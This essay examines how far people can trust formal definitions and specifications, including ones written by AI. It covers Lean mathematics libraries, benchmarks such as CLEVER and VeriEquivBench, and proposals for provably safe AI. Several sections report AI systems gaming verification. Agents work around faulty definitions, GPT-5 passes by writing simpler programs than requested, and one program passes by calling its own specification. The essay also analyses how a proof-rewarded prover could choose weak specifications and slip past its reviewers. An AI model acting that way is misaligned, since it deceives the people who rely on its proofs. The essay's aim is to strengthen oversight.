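These requirements rule out the evil definition, because some maps aren't zero. They also rule out a subtler one that gets Ext⁰ right and makes everything else zero. Let X₁ be the even numbers, X₂ and Y the integers, and X₃ the integers modulo 2. If Ext¹ were zero, every map from the even numbers to the integers would extend to all the integers. Halving is such a map, but it doesn't extend, because it would have to send 1 to ½, which isn't an integer.

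But a list of requirements can also contain a mistake, and the simplified code in the paper has one. The sequence needs a *connecting map* that sends a map X₁ → Y to zero exactly when that map extends to X₂. In the printed code, the connecting map depends on X₁ and Y but not on X₂. If X₁ is the even numbers and Y is the integers, the halving map extends when X₂ is also the even numbers but not when X₂ is all the integers. The same connecting map would therefore have to send halving to zero and also not send it to zero. The code is only an illustration, and a real project would have exposed the mistake because nobody could have replaced that `sorry` with a proof. Until then, contributors could have used the impossible requirement to prove anything.

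The method also made definitions easier to change. The team later needed a more general Ext and replaced the definition. Proofs that used only the listed properties should still work after such a change, and Lean flags any that depended on the old details.

### What the tests can establish

Commelin and Topaz's team collected facts about each object in the main theorem in a folder of examples. They compare this to the "duck test", in which something that looks, swims and quacks like a duck is probably a duck. Because the theorem depends on several thousand definitions, the examples are meant to let outsiders trust the definitions without unwinding them.

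Examples and non-examples both help test a definition. The folder includes a proof that, for a clock with n hours, Ext¹ of the clock with itself is again a clock with n hours. This rules out any definition that gets clocks wrong, but a definition that was right for clocks and zero for everything else would still pass. Non-examples matter because a definition can include every intended example and still be too broad, as the first definition of a polyhedron was.

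If two people define an object in different ways and prove the definitions equivalent, they are unlikely to have made the same slip, but they may share a misunderstanding. Two definitions can also agree in every case people have examined and then differ once someone extends the theory, as happened with the primes.

The strongest test for showing that a definition matches the intended object is a theorem that singles out that object. The examples folder records that Lean's real numbers form a complete ordered field. By a standard theorem, any two such fields are the same apart from the names of their elements, so this fact is enough to show that Lean's definition matches the usual one. Ext is unique once its higher groups are also required to vanish for projective objects. A theorem of this kind also identified Mathlib's zeta function. The reader still has to recognise that the listed properties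 are the right ones. The test also works only for particular objects, so it can't check a definition of "polyhedron", which covers many different things.

*Success in later proofs* is the only test that bears on whether a definition is worth having, and it can also reveal mistakes. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes AI agents that formalised a logic textbook. One long definition ended with a condition on a rule for proving that something is true of every x. Such a condition typically requires x to be arbitrary. Without it, someone who had assumed that x is even could conclude that every number is even. The agent left the condition out, and the early checks missed it. Later an agent kept failing to prove a theorem about the rule and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. At that point a human expert can trace the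 failure to the missing condition.

The same work reports that definitions can also gradually become so loose that later lemmas are trivial, in which case no proof fails and the error goes unnoticed. It also found that agents that inherit a faulty statement tend to work around it instead of correcting it, so a definition may appear successful because other code works around its faults.

Commelin and Topaz say that subtle errors that trivialise a theorem are rare in practice, because an honest mathematician works from a mental picture of the objects. That assumption was reasonable for their project, but it is much less safe for an AI rewarded in training for every accepted proof.

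### From powers to perfectoid spaces

The number of definitions a statement depends on varies widely. Fermat's Last Theorem needs only school arithmetic, and the Riemann hypothesis adds one hard function, the zeta function, which two theorems identify.

The journalist Hartnett reports that Kevin Buzzard, Patrick Massot and Johan Commelin combined over 3,000 definitions and 30,000 connections between those definitions to define Scholze's perfectoid spaces in Lean. They could do very little with the result afterwards, because Lean's library was too small for them to state the questions in which such spaces arise. Massot called it "a bit ridiculous" that Lean had perfectoid spaces but not complex analysis, and Buzzard called the project a "gimmick". Nobody could yet test the definition by using it in later proofs, so trust in it rested on the three experts and on the parts that other people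 already used.

Some authors now print what readers need to check. *Formalising Linear Elliptic PDE Theory in Lean 4* (2026) gives the Lean code for each definition that its main statements use, and it separately discusses "the part of the audit that the kernel cannot perform". This works for one paper, but it's harder to imagine for a whole field.

On 4 November 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, an online reference work of about 7,500 pages on the foundations of modern algebraic geometry. Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* says the Lean version has about 16 million lines and is the largest integrated, reusable library of formal mathematics ever built. Permanent tags link the Lean code to the passages it formalises, so a reader can compare the two.

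The project's website, Axiom Math's *Stacks Project in Lean*, explains how people check the definitions. The library has two parts. StacksCore contains code that a person has compared with the Stacks Project and brought up to Mathlib's standards. StacksFrontier contains code by AI agents that nobody has yet reviewed this way. Lean checks every proof in both. Axiom invites volunteers to review code in StacksFrontier and move it into StacksCore, and asks anyone who formalises something new to submit the exact statement to a maintainer before starting the proof.

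| Statement or library | What stands behind it | What people can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Powers of whole numbers | School arithmetic |
| Riemann hypothesis | Mathlib's zeta function | Two theorems that identify the function |
| Liquid tensor experiment | Several thousand definitions | A folder of examples and characteristic properties |
| Perfectoid spaces | Over 3,000 definitions | At first, hardly any theorems |
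| Stacks Project | Definitions from about 7,500 pages | The text, where a person has compared them |

The split between StacksCore and StacksFrontier accurately shows where the work has gone. If one line in twenty belonged to a definition or the statement of a theorem, reviewers would have 800,000 lines to read. People can use parts of the library before reviewers finish, since a single theorem depends on only part of it. Still, AI agents can import definitions from StacksFrontier as easily as from StacksCore.

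Axiom's agents also had help that people won't have in a new field. Mathematicians have been writing and correcting the Stacks Project since Johan de Jong started it in 2005, and they had already decided which notions algebraic geometry needs. The agents had to express those notions in Lean and make them work together, which is hard, but someone who knows the text can tell whether they succeeded.

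Less than three weeks before the release, seven mathematicians and Lean developers, including Avigad, Buzzard, Commelin and Topaz, warned about projects of this size in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026). They support the general aim but are "deeply concerned" by calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They write that formalising mathematics badly will at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. Bad definitions are one possible cause, because once thousands of theorems use a definition, replacing it can mean repairing every proof that relies on its details.

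### One good definition in 62

Ilin and Nugent measured how well an AI agent writes its own definitions. In spring 2026 they gave Claude Code the Lean statement of a theorem by Alexander Grothendieck, together with a textbook proof. They wrote the statement themselves using only Mathlib's definitions, so the agent couldn't make the theorem trivial. After nine active days they had a complete proof of about 5,000 lines. They call this remarkable and say it wasn't possible a year earlier.

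One of them, an expert on Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the code as a library that other people might use. The agent had written 62 definitions. The expert judged that exactly one was done properly, and the agent had probably modelled that one on a similar definition in Mathlib. Many of the others were accurate but badly chosen:

- One duplicated a definition in Mathlib under a long name that referred to three things it had nothing to do with.
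- One saved a single character of typing.
- One was correct but covered only groups on a topological space, when the same construction works much more widely. Anyone who later needed the general version would have to build it and then transfer every theorem.

The agents spent two more weeks revising the code in response to the review. They renamed files, removed unnecessary conditions from theorems when asked, and tidied up proofs, but the second review found that the definitions had not noticeably improved. Ilin and Nugent attribute the difference to how easy it is to tell when a task is finished. An agent can confirm that no file uses an old name any more, but not that a definition will suit proofs nobody has written yet.

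This is a single project, and the expert who judged it was one of the authors and knew which version was which. Models have also improved since then. The agent did considerably better with the dimension of a space, a simpler notion, when the reviewer asked specifically for a set of basic lemmas about it. So the poor result may be partly because the agent had been told to aim for a finished proof.

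Larger projects have begun to score more than whether the code compiles. Groupe Calcul (2026), in slides about agents that formalised 26 textbooks, counts a definition or theorem as a success only if it compiles and an expert or another language model judges it faithful to the textbook. This score doesn't measure whether a definition is a good one to build on.

### Programs that invent concepts

Some researchers have tried to write programs that invent concepts. In the late 1990s Simon Colton's program HR invented the *refactorable* numbers, which are divisible by the number of their divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors, and 6 divides 12. HR also found that every odd refactorable number is a perfect square. Two mathematicians had already introduced the same numbers in 1990 under another name, so people had thought the concept worth a paper, but number theory hardly depends on it.

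*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a modern version, a program that can define new objects, make conjectures about them and try to prove them. Because it can produce endless definitions like "purple", it needs a way to choose which ones to pursue. A language model wrote and gradually improved functions that score how interesting an object is. These functions did better than hand-written ones, measured by how much elementary number theory and finite field theory the program rediscovered.

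Rediscovery is a sensible test because people already know the rediscovered concepts are good. But it gives no credit for a useful concept nobody has thought of, and a program that did well might just have learned what human mathematicians tend to like.

Axiom makes a stronger claim about taste. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, chief executive Carina Hong told Mehta that one of the company's Lean experts first had to teach the agents a human sense of taste, but that over time they picked it up on their own. She offered no measurements. A second review like Ilin and Nugent's, with independent experts who didn't know which definitions came from AI, would test this well.

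### Could a machine learn this judgement?

There is a decent case that AI could learn to choose good definitions. Mathlib's history records thousands of definitions that people proposed, rejected, generalised or replaced, often with their reasons, and a model can learn from that record. Researchers could also partly measure how fruitful a definition is by adding it to a library and counting how many proofs become shorter or how many new theorems AI agents can prove. If agents can produce proofs quickly, researchers could try a hundred versions of "polyhedron" in an afternoon and see what follows from each. The fictional class in Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* needed a long argument to get through a handful, and the history behind that argument took more than a century.

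But measures of this kind are easy to satisfy in unhelpful ways. One of Ilin and Nugent's automatic loops rewarded the agent for shortening the code. The agent removed real redundancy, but the definitions stayed poor. A score based on quick results would also penalise ideas that can take decades or longer to confirm. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* uses Copernicus's model of circular orbits around the sun to show that a better theory can at first make worse predictions than the one it replaces.

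Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, doubts that mathematicians should be optimising for results at all. He told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 that the field needs to start asking philosophical questions about its goals and values, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). He went further at Caltech on 9 October, three days after OpenAI released its 722 papers. The Indian Express reports that he called solving problems only a means to broader ends and said "further blind optimization" of it is now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore the landscape but aren't places to live. He argued that failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the solution, so solving a problem too quickly may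 prevent ideas that would have emerged along the way.

Thurston had seen something similar happen without AI. In the 1970s he proved theorem after theorem about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and within a few years most other people had left the subject. He blamed his own papers, which gave the results without the way of thinking behind them, and didn't think the subject was exhausted. In news.at's *Mathematik und KI*, the number theorist Frank Calegari similarly says that interest fell once the classification of finite simple groups was complete, although rich questions remained. He thinks that choosing worthwhile problems may come to matter more than producing proofs, and he wants authors to explain why their results are interesting.

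Tao, Thurston and Calegari are talking about what mathematics is for, and an AI might learn to serve those aims and so choose definitions well. But it would need to know whose aims they were. Ilin and Nugent concede that the agent's cluttered code could be useful in a large store of results that other AI agents search, even though it is useless in a library that people maintain. The same 61 definitions could therefore be acceptable for AI agents but bad for people. Similarly, someone who wants Euler's formula has a reason to exclude the picture frame from the polyhedra, but someone working out how much cardboard a box needs does not.

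## Whether specifications written by AI can be trusted

Ilin and Nugent's agent had to prove a goal that people had written. Several benchmarks now measure how often AI writes correct specifications itself, mostly for short programming tasks where people already know the answer. The best 2026 models do well on these tasks, but exactly how well is unclear because the benchmarks' reference answers are often wrong.

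### Four specifications for sorting

Suppose an AI has to sort lists of whole numbers, and it writes the program, the specification and the proof. It could write any of these specifications:

| Specification | Programs that meet it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | Many, including one that always returns an empty list |
| The output is in order and is a rearrangement of the input | Only programs that sort |
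| The same, assuming that the input isn't empty and that item i differs from item j for all positions i and j | Every program |
| The output is whatever the program returns | Every program |

The first has the same gap as Livshits's sample test. An empty list has no items out of order, so the proof for the program that returns it takes one line.

The rearrangement condition rules out that program, because the empty list isn't a rearrangement of 3, 1, 2. It also leaves only one acceptable output for each input, since an ordered rearrangement has to start with the smallest item, continue with the smallest of the rest, and so on. The proof now has to show that the program never loses or adds an item.

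The AI added the extra assumption to exclude lists with repeated items, but forgot to say that i and j are different positions. When they are the same, the assumption requires an item to differ from itself, so no list satisfies it. Assuming that a list does satisfy it leads to a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, including that the output is sorted. The proof works even for a program that always returns the number 7. A reviewer who reads only the part of the specification about the output will find nothing wrong.

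If the specification repeats the program, the equation to be proved has the same expression on both sides, and Lean accepts the proof immediately. If the program wrongly drops repeated items, turning 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2, the specification requires the same wrong output. De Moura's idea of using a slow program as the specification avoids this problem only because a person can see that the slow program is right.

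### How benchmarks score specifications

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) provides a reference specification for each of 189 small Lean tasks and compares the model's version with it. The model's precondition should accept the same inputs as the reference, and its postcondition should accept the same outputs. One task is to delete the item at position k from a list, counting from 0, and the reference requires k to be less than the list's length. If a model wrote "less than the length minus 1", the program wouldn't have to handle the last item. If it wrote "less than the length plus 1", the program would have to delete an item that doesn't exist. An AI prover first tries to prove that the two versions match, and if it can't, the benchmark uses test cases.

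OpenAI's o3 had the best score in 2025, with 52.3% of its specifications right. Allaham and colleagues' question-asking system reached 65.6% with 2026 models. Both were tested on 189 Lean tasks, probably the same ones.

*CLEVER* (2025) has a stricter test of 161 tasks. The model writes a specification without seeing the reference and then has to prove in Lean that the two are equivalent. In the original trials, the best system succeeded on three tasks. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with agents running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Claude did best, succeeding on 67 tasks over several rounds of attempts.

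Many of the remaining failures came from flaws in the benchmark. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. For 13 more tasks, the description allowed two reasonable readings, and the models chose a different one from the reference. Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty references. For most of the others, the agents proved that a program met the faulty specification.

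The agents judged their own specifications valid for between 87.0% and 98.8% of the tasks, depending on the model. The researchers inspected Claude's work, but these figures still rest mainly on AI judgement. The 80 tasks with sound references provide a more reliable measure. Claude proved its specification equivalent to the reference for 58 of them (72.5%) on its first attempt, with minimal instructions, and for 65 (81%) over all its attempts. Of the 15 it missed, 13 were the tasks with two reasonable readings.

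This result strongly supports the third view, though the test conditions were favourable. CLEVER adapts its tasks from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises published in 2021, and the models have probably seen many solutions to them.

### Scores that measure something else

Another result on HumanEval looks much worse. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models with a method called COINS, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on only 28.05% of the exercises. To pass, a specification had to compile in the proof assistant Rocq, and an AI prover had to prove that the specification accepted the right output in every test (about 756 per exercise on average). The specification failed if the prover could show that it accepted any of ten wrong outputs.

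Experts had also written and cross-checked a specification for each exercise. The same prover could show that these accepted all the right outputs only 30.49% of the time. Gemini's specifications therefore did almost as well as the experts', and the prover was probably the main limit. (About 22% of Gemini's specifications didn't compile.)

Proof scores also depend heavily on a model's tools. When Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues supplied the specifications for Verina's tasks in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Claude Opus 4.6 proved 15.3% of its own programs correct. In the CLEVER audit, an agent that ran the same model and could search Lean's library proved programs correct for 70 of 78 tasks with sound references. The tasks differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

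In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) try to check specifications without reference specifications to compare them to. Their 2,389 problems use Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier. A specification passes if it allows exactly the outputs that the model's own program produces. Suppose the program returns the larger of a and b, but the specification requires only that the output be at least a. When a is 3 and b is 5, the program returns 5 but the specification also allows 4, so the specification fails.

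On a set of newly composed problems, GPT-5 had the highest pass rate, 2.65% with four attempts per problem. It often passed by writing a simpler program than the user had asked for. The score can't detect this, because a wrong program still matches a specification that describes it exactly. The score also penalises specifications that deliberately allow several right answers, such as "name a common divisor".

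| Benchmark | Tasks | What a specification must match | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | 189 | A reference, by proof or tests | 52.3% (o3) |
| CLEVER | 161 | A reference, by proof | 67 tasks, 65 of them among the 80 with sound references (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| COINS | 164 | Right and wrong outputs | 28.05% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) |
| VeriEquivBench | 2,389 | The model's own program | 2.65% (GPT-5) |

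### Mathematical statements

Chen and colleagues cited a 43% faithfulness rate for AI-written mathematics. That rate covers only proved statements, which are more often too weak, so it isn't directly comparable with the 14% error rate in Formal Conjectures.

Both figures also depend on the judges. CLEVER's developers agreed with every finding about their benchmark, but they had read the agents' arguments first. Asking two experts to judge the same statements separately would measure human agreement better. If they disagreed about one statement in ten, a model that scored 95% might be no more faithful than one that scored 90%.

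Equivalence proofs are less useful for theorems than for programs. In ordinary logic any two true statements are equivalent, so Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. If two AI systems formalise the same theorem and somebody proves both versions, proving them equivalent adds nothing. An equivalence proof is informative only when it is much easier than a proof of either version, for example when a few lines of rewriting turn one into the other.

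### Checking without a reference answer

The simplest check is to run the specification on examples. Somebody who couldn't write a specification for sorting can still sort 3, 1, 2 by hand and check that the specification accepts 1, 2, 3 and rejects the empty list. This exposes a specification that says only "the output is in order", because the empty list is in order too. It also exposes an impossible assumption, because no example satisfies it. Yang and colleagues point out that proving the specification accepts a wrong output shows that it is faulty, but when a proof fails, the fault may lie with either the specification or the prover.

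Reviewers can also test a specification by altering the program and checking whether the specification rejects the new version. In one HumanEval exercise, the program must sort only the items at positions divisible by three, counting from zero, so 5, 9, 2, 4 becomes 4, 9, 2, 5. The specification has three conditions: the output is a rearrangement of the input, the other positions are unchanged, and the chosen positions are in order. If the writer forgot the second condition, a reviewer could change the program to sort the whole list, and the specification would still accept the result, 2, 4, 5, 9.

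*SpecSyn* (2026) uses altered programs to find and strengthen weak specifications. *SpecRL* (2026) alters the outputs instead and scores a specification by the share of wrong outputs it rejects. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) notes that the method can raise false alarms when a task has several right answers, because an altered output may also be right. A specification that contains a copy of the original program also gets a perfect score, even if the program is wrong, because it rejects every altered version that behaves differently.

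Another check is a read-back like Prove2Me's. Zeng and colleagues used Grok 4 to translate specifications into plain language and reported a success rate of 82.98%, with Claude 4 as the only judge. But readers can miss an omission in the specification even when the translation is perfect. "Returns a list in ascending order" accurately translates the weak sorting specification, and most people would read it as a description of sorting.

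Proving that two independently written specifications are equivalent is potentially the strongest of these checks, because it covers every input. But equivalence has to be defined carefully. In CLEVER, two specifications are equivalent if a program meets one exactly when it meets the other. This is trivially true if no program can meet either, and Claude proved two faulty pairs equivalent that way. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications point by point instead, or showing that some program meets each of them.

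In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) tried a similar check on the eligibility rules of 96 clinical trials. One model wrote a formal specification of the numerical rules, another wrote a program, and the Dafny verifier checked whether the program met the specification. In an early version, both models worked from the same list of extracted facts, and they agreed on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. This agreement was poor evidence because the shared list gave them hardly any opportunity to disagree.

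When each model read the original text separately, two copies of GPT-4.1-mini agreed on 59.3% of the documents that could be compared, and two newer small models agreed on 34.4%. Some of the disagreement came from the instructions, which told one model to follow the wording literally and the other to infer limits that the text only implied. For example, a literal reader of "adults under 65" would record only the upper age limit, while the other would add a minimum of 18. In one case, a program passed by calling the specification instead of computing the answer.

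Disagreements like these help people decide what to check. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two writers may have made the same mistake.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

If each of two writers gets 10% of specifications wrong, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of tasks. If they always make the same mistakes, they will agree on a wrong specification 10% of the time, and comparing their specifications will not reveal any of the errors.

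Engineers encountered this problem in *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, using 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Students at two universities wrote the versions from the same specification, without communicating. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. Some supporters of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

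In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They gave the agents the original specification and tested 48 of the resulting programs on a million inputs. Of these inputs, 429 caused at least two programs to fail, whereas about 115 would be expected to do so if the programs failed independently.

Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometry mistake. The task includes checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has radius 13, although a circle of radius 5 is enough. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs by agents from several companies.

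Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But the worst groups failed 419 times, because two programs with the same mistake can outvote the third. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs gave 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all five.

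Those studies tested programs, and their results may not hold for specifications. In the CLEVER audit, 81 tasks had a faulty reference or helper definition, and each agent proved its own specification equivalent to the reference on only two of them. The AI writers rarely repeated the human writers' mistakes, which is somewhat encouraging. But 48 of the 80 faulty references contained slips in Lean, such as "and" in place of "if … then", which another writer has little reason to repeat. Two writers are more likely to share a misreading of an ambiguous description. If all the agents had misread a task in the same way as the reference's writer, the audit would probably have missed the error.

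### When a weaker specification pays

An honest writer may produce a specification that is too weak by mistake, but a prover rewarded for every accepted proof has an incentive to write weak ones, because they are easier to prove. The prover can do this without intending to deceive. Suppose that each draft independently has a 5% chance of being too weak and that the prover can't prove any of the correct drafts. If it writes 20 drafts per task and submits whichever one it can prove, it will have at least one weak draft to submit on about 64% of tasks (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Training that rewards accepted proofs then makes weak drafts more common.

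GPT-5's simplified programs in VeriEquivBench and the program that called its own specification both look like this, although neither case shows that the model meant to cheat. Ye and colleagues guard against it by requiring the final proof to use the reference specification instead of the model's own. That works in a benchmark, but new work has no reference specification.

A prover with this incentive can also defeat the checks. If it chooses the examples, it can leave out the revealing ones. If it can predict which wrong outputs a reviewer will try, it can write a specification that rejects those and little else. It can word the plain-language translation so that an omission sounds natural. And if a copy of the same model writes the second specification, both specifications may have the same convenient gap.

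The reviewer therefore has to be outside the prover's influence. In practice, that would require at least the following:

- Somebody other than the prover approves the specification before the search for a proof begins, and any later change needs a new review.
- The reviewer chooses the examples and alterations, and the prover doesn't see them in advance.
- The prover doesn't write the translation that the reviewer reads.
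- The reviewer gains nothing when a proof goes through.

Another AI could meet these conditions. But agents from several companies made the circle mistake in their programs, so a different company's model could still miss what the prover missed. People would need to measure how often it catches what the prover missed.

### Planting faults

The most informative experiment would be a fuller version of the test for short texts, in which researchers remove a condition from a specification and count how many readers notice. Researchers would start with specifications they have good reason to trust, remove a condition from some, add an impossible assumption to others, and leave the rest unchanged to measure false alarms. The specifications would range in length from a few lines to thousands, and in subject from sorting to topics the reviewers barely know. An AI could choose some of the faults and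 earn a reward for each one reviewers miss, to imitate a prover that gains from weak specifications.

If reviewers still caught nearly all the faults as specifications grew longer and less familiar, people could reasonably let AI draft the specifications. If reviewers caught far fewer, their approval would be least reliable for new work, where people most want AI to write the specification.

Two studies come close, although both used faults that were already there and fairly short, familiar tasks. In the CLEVER audit, the list of 81 faulty tasks came from Claude's runs, so it excludes any fault Claude missed. GPT-5.4, working separately, judged the benchmark's specification to be at fault in 76 of them (94%), and Kimi did so in 62 (77%). GPT-5.4 raised false alarms on eight of the 80 sound tasks, and Kimi on one. Both reviewers had an advantage because each could compare the reference specification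 with one it had written itself.

The other study concerns 50 Dafny programs with specifications written by experts. An earlier review had reported that five of the specifications (10%) were wrong. Zeng and colleagues used their equivalence score to find nine more with errors or ambiguities. By that count, the earlier review had caught 5 of 14. Some of the nine are debatable, though. For a program that swaps the first and last items of an array, the researchers added a condition that the array keeps its length, which is always true because Dafny arrays have a fixed length.

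## Proving AI systems safe when someone must first define harm

The specifications in those tests described short programs. *Guaranteed safe AI* would need specifications of what an AI may do to the world, including to people. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this name to a family of proposals in which an AI's outputs take effect only after a program has checked that they are safe. The check needs three components:

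- A *world model* predicts what could happen as a result of the AI's actions.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* establishes how well the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. (It may have to find the proof as well as check it.)

Let π be the AI's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and let m be the world model. The specification is a function φ that assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or estimates φ(π, m), and people decide which numbers are good enough. The verifier doesn't check whether m matches the real world or whether φ captures what people care about.

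Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't make powerful AI safe enough, because testers can miss serious failures. They draw a comparison with bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Engineers later used a better theory of structures to bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

### Who would write each part

The proposal ranks the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. For world models, level 0 is no model, level 1 is a black-box simulator, level 3 is a set of causal models that experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model because the specification must hold in every possible world.

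The scale for verifiers runs from no guarantee, through increasingly thorough testing, to a proven limit on the probability of failure at level 9. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where testers know how much of the system's possible behaviour they haven't tested.

The ranking of specifications shows how much work each option would leave to people:

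| Level | Safety specification | What people would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | Human judges' impressions | Judge the system |
| 2 | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Write the rules and trust the AI's reading |
| 3 | Formal rules for a few limited properties | Write those rules |
| 4 | Formal rules that use concepts an AI has learned | Write the rules and trust the learned concepts |
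| 5 | Formal rules that an AI has written | Read and approve every part |
| 6 | Formal rules for safety in general | Write all of them |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | Know what that is |

Level 7 is adequate by definition, but nobody could tell that they had reached it.

### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had already made the stronger claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of an AI more capable than people. They want computers to run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets a specification. AI would write the code and the proof, as in Tegmark's vericoding, but the specification would stay "in the hands of humans", with AI helping to make sure nothing is missing.

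In 2023 they considered the code and the proof the hard parts. Both have since become much easier, as Claude's work on zlib shows.

Tegmark and Omohundro set aside requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and start with easier ones. For example, they think it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That is true if "valid" means only that the password matches the one on file, but a thief with a stolen password also meets that condition. Elsewhere, they mention that for 15 years the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that nobody could launch a missile without the right code might have been correct, but it would not have stopped someone who guessed the code.

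### Safety is narrower than correctness

The proposal's best answer to the specification problem is that a safety property can leave out most of what makes an output good. A specification for a self-driving car can forbid collisions without defining the best route. People can judge routes without a proof, because a bad route only wastes time.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can write down exactly which camera images show a pedestrian, but engineers can specify how far a car must stay from one. A specification can also be cautious and forbid some harmless actions along with the dangerous ones.

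People can then reuse the specification for many outputs and for later AI systems, so they don't have to write a new one each time. They can also reuse the world model, as long as the world doesn't change too much. But Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI will itself create unfamiliar situations.

They also point out that a narrow specification, which uses a simple substitute for "harm", may match people's judgement in normal situations but fail once an AI optimises against it. The stronger the AI, the more accurate the specification may have to be.

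### A power grid with a frequency limit

Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, mentions a neural network that keeps a power grid stable. A much simplified grid with invented numbers shows what people would have to define. When power stations supply less than customers use, the grid's frequency falls. The specification is that the frequency must not fall below 49.5 hertz in the next hour. The world model consists of these assumptions:

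- The frequency is at least 49.8 hertz at the start.
- Each gigawatt of missing supply lowers it by 0.1 hertz per second.
- No more than 1 gigawatt of supply fails at once, and the frequency recovers to 49.8 before anything else fails.
- The AI can make batteries replace the missing supply within 2 seconds.

If the AI always calls on the batteries, the frequency falls by at most 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2 hertz, to 49.6, so the controller meets the specification. The world model only has to allow for everything that could really happen, and doesn't predict which power station will fail, or when. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a *sound overapproximation*.

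This specification has a clear boundary because engineers can measure frequency and agree on a limit. But it is only partial, since a controller could keep the frequency up by cutting off a city whenever supply ran short. To forbid this, people would have to add a rule about customers to the specification and include who has electricity in the world model.

Software can have an even clearer boundary. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an AI that translates programs from C to Rust. The Rust version must behave like the C original and avoid listed kinds of security flaw. The world model needs to cover only the program's possible inputs and what an attacker can do.

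### A molecule that must not harm anyone

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification for automated medical research could limit how harmful the molecules are. They also describe an AI that decides which DNA and other biological sequences a laboratory may make. It should reject sequences that people could use to produce pathogens, poisons or anything else that damages health, and accept beneficial ones. They describe the world model for this task in a single phrase, "The relationship between molecular structures and pathology", although that relationship covers a large part of medicine.

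For a new drug, somebody would have to define at least:

- who might take it, including people who are pregnant, ill or on other medicines
- the doses to consider, and whether to include deliberate misuse
- which effects count as harm, and how to weigh a common headache against a rare liver failure
- how many years of later effects to include
- what outcome to compare the drug's effects with
- how large a risk is acceptable

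The world model would then have to connect the molecule's structure with all of these effects.

An appendix to the proposal formally defines harm. Each outcome has a utility from 0 to 1, and the situation has a default utility. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a patient's utility is 0.3 without treatment, 0.8 with the usual drug and 0.6 with the new one. Whether the new drug causes harm depends on the default, even though the biology is the same. It causes no harm if the default is no treatment, because 0.6 is more than 0.3, but it does if the default is the usual drug, because 0.6 is less than 0.8 and the doctor could have prescribed the usual drug. Dalrymple and colleagues call this definition of harm a starting point and say that applying it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly,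 a challenge".

A perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough either. They note that whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

A narrower property would be much easier to specify. Their paper also proposes DNA synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, so people could supply a list of forbidden sequences and require the machine to refuse any match. This would help against known pathogens but not new ones, which are a large part of what people fear from an AI that knows more biology than they do.

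### Dickson's objections

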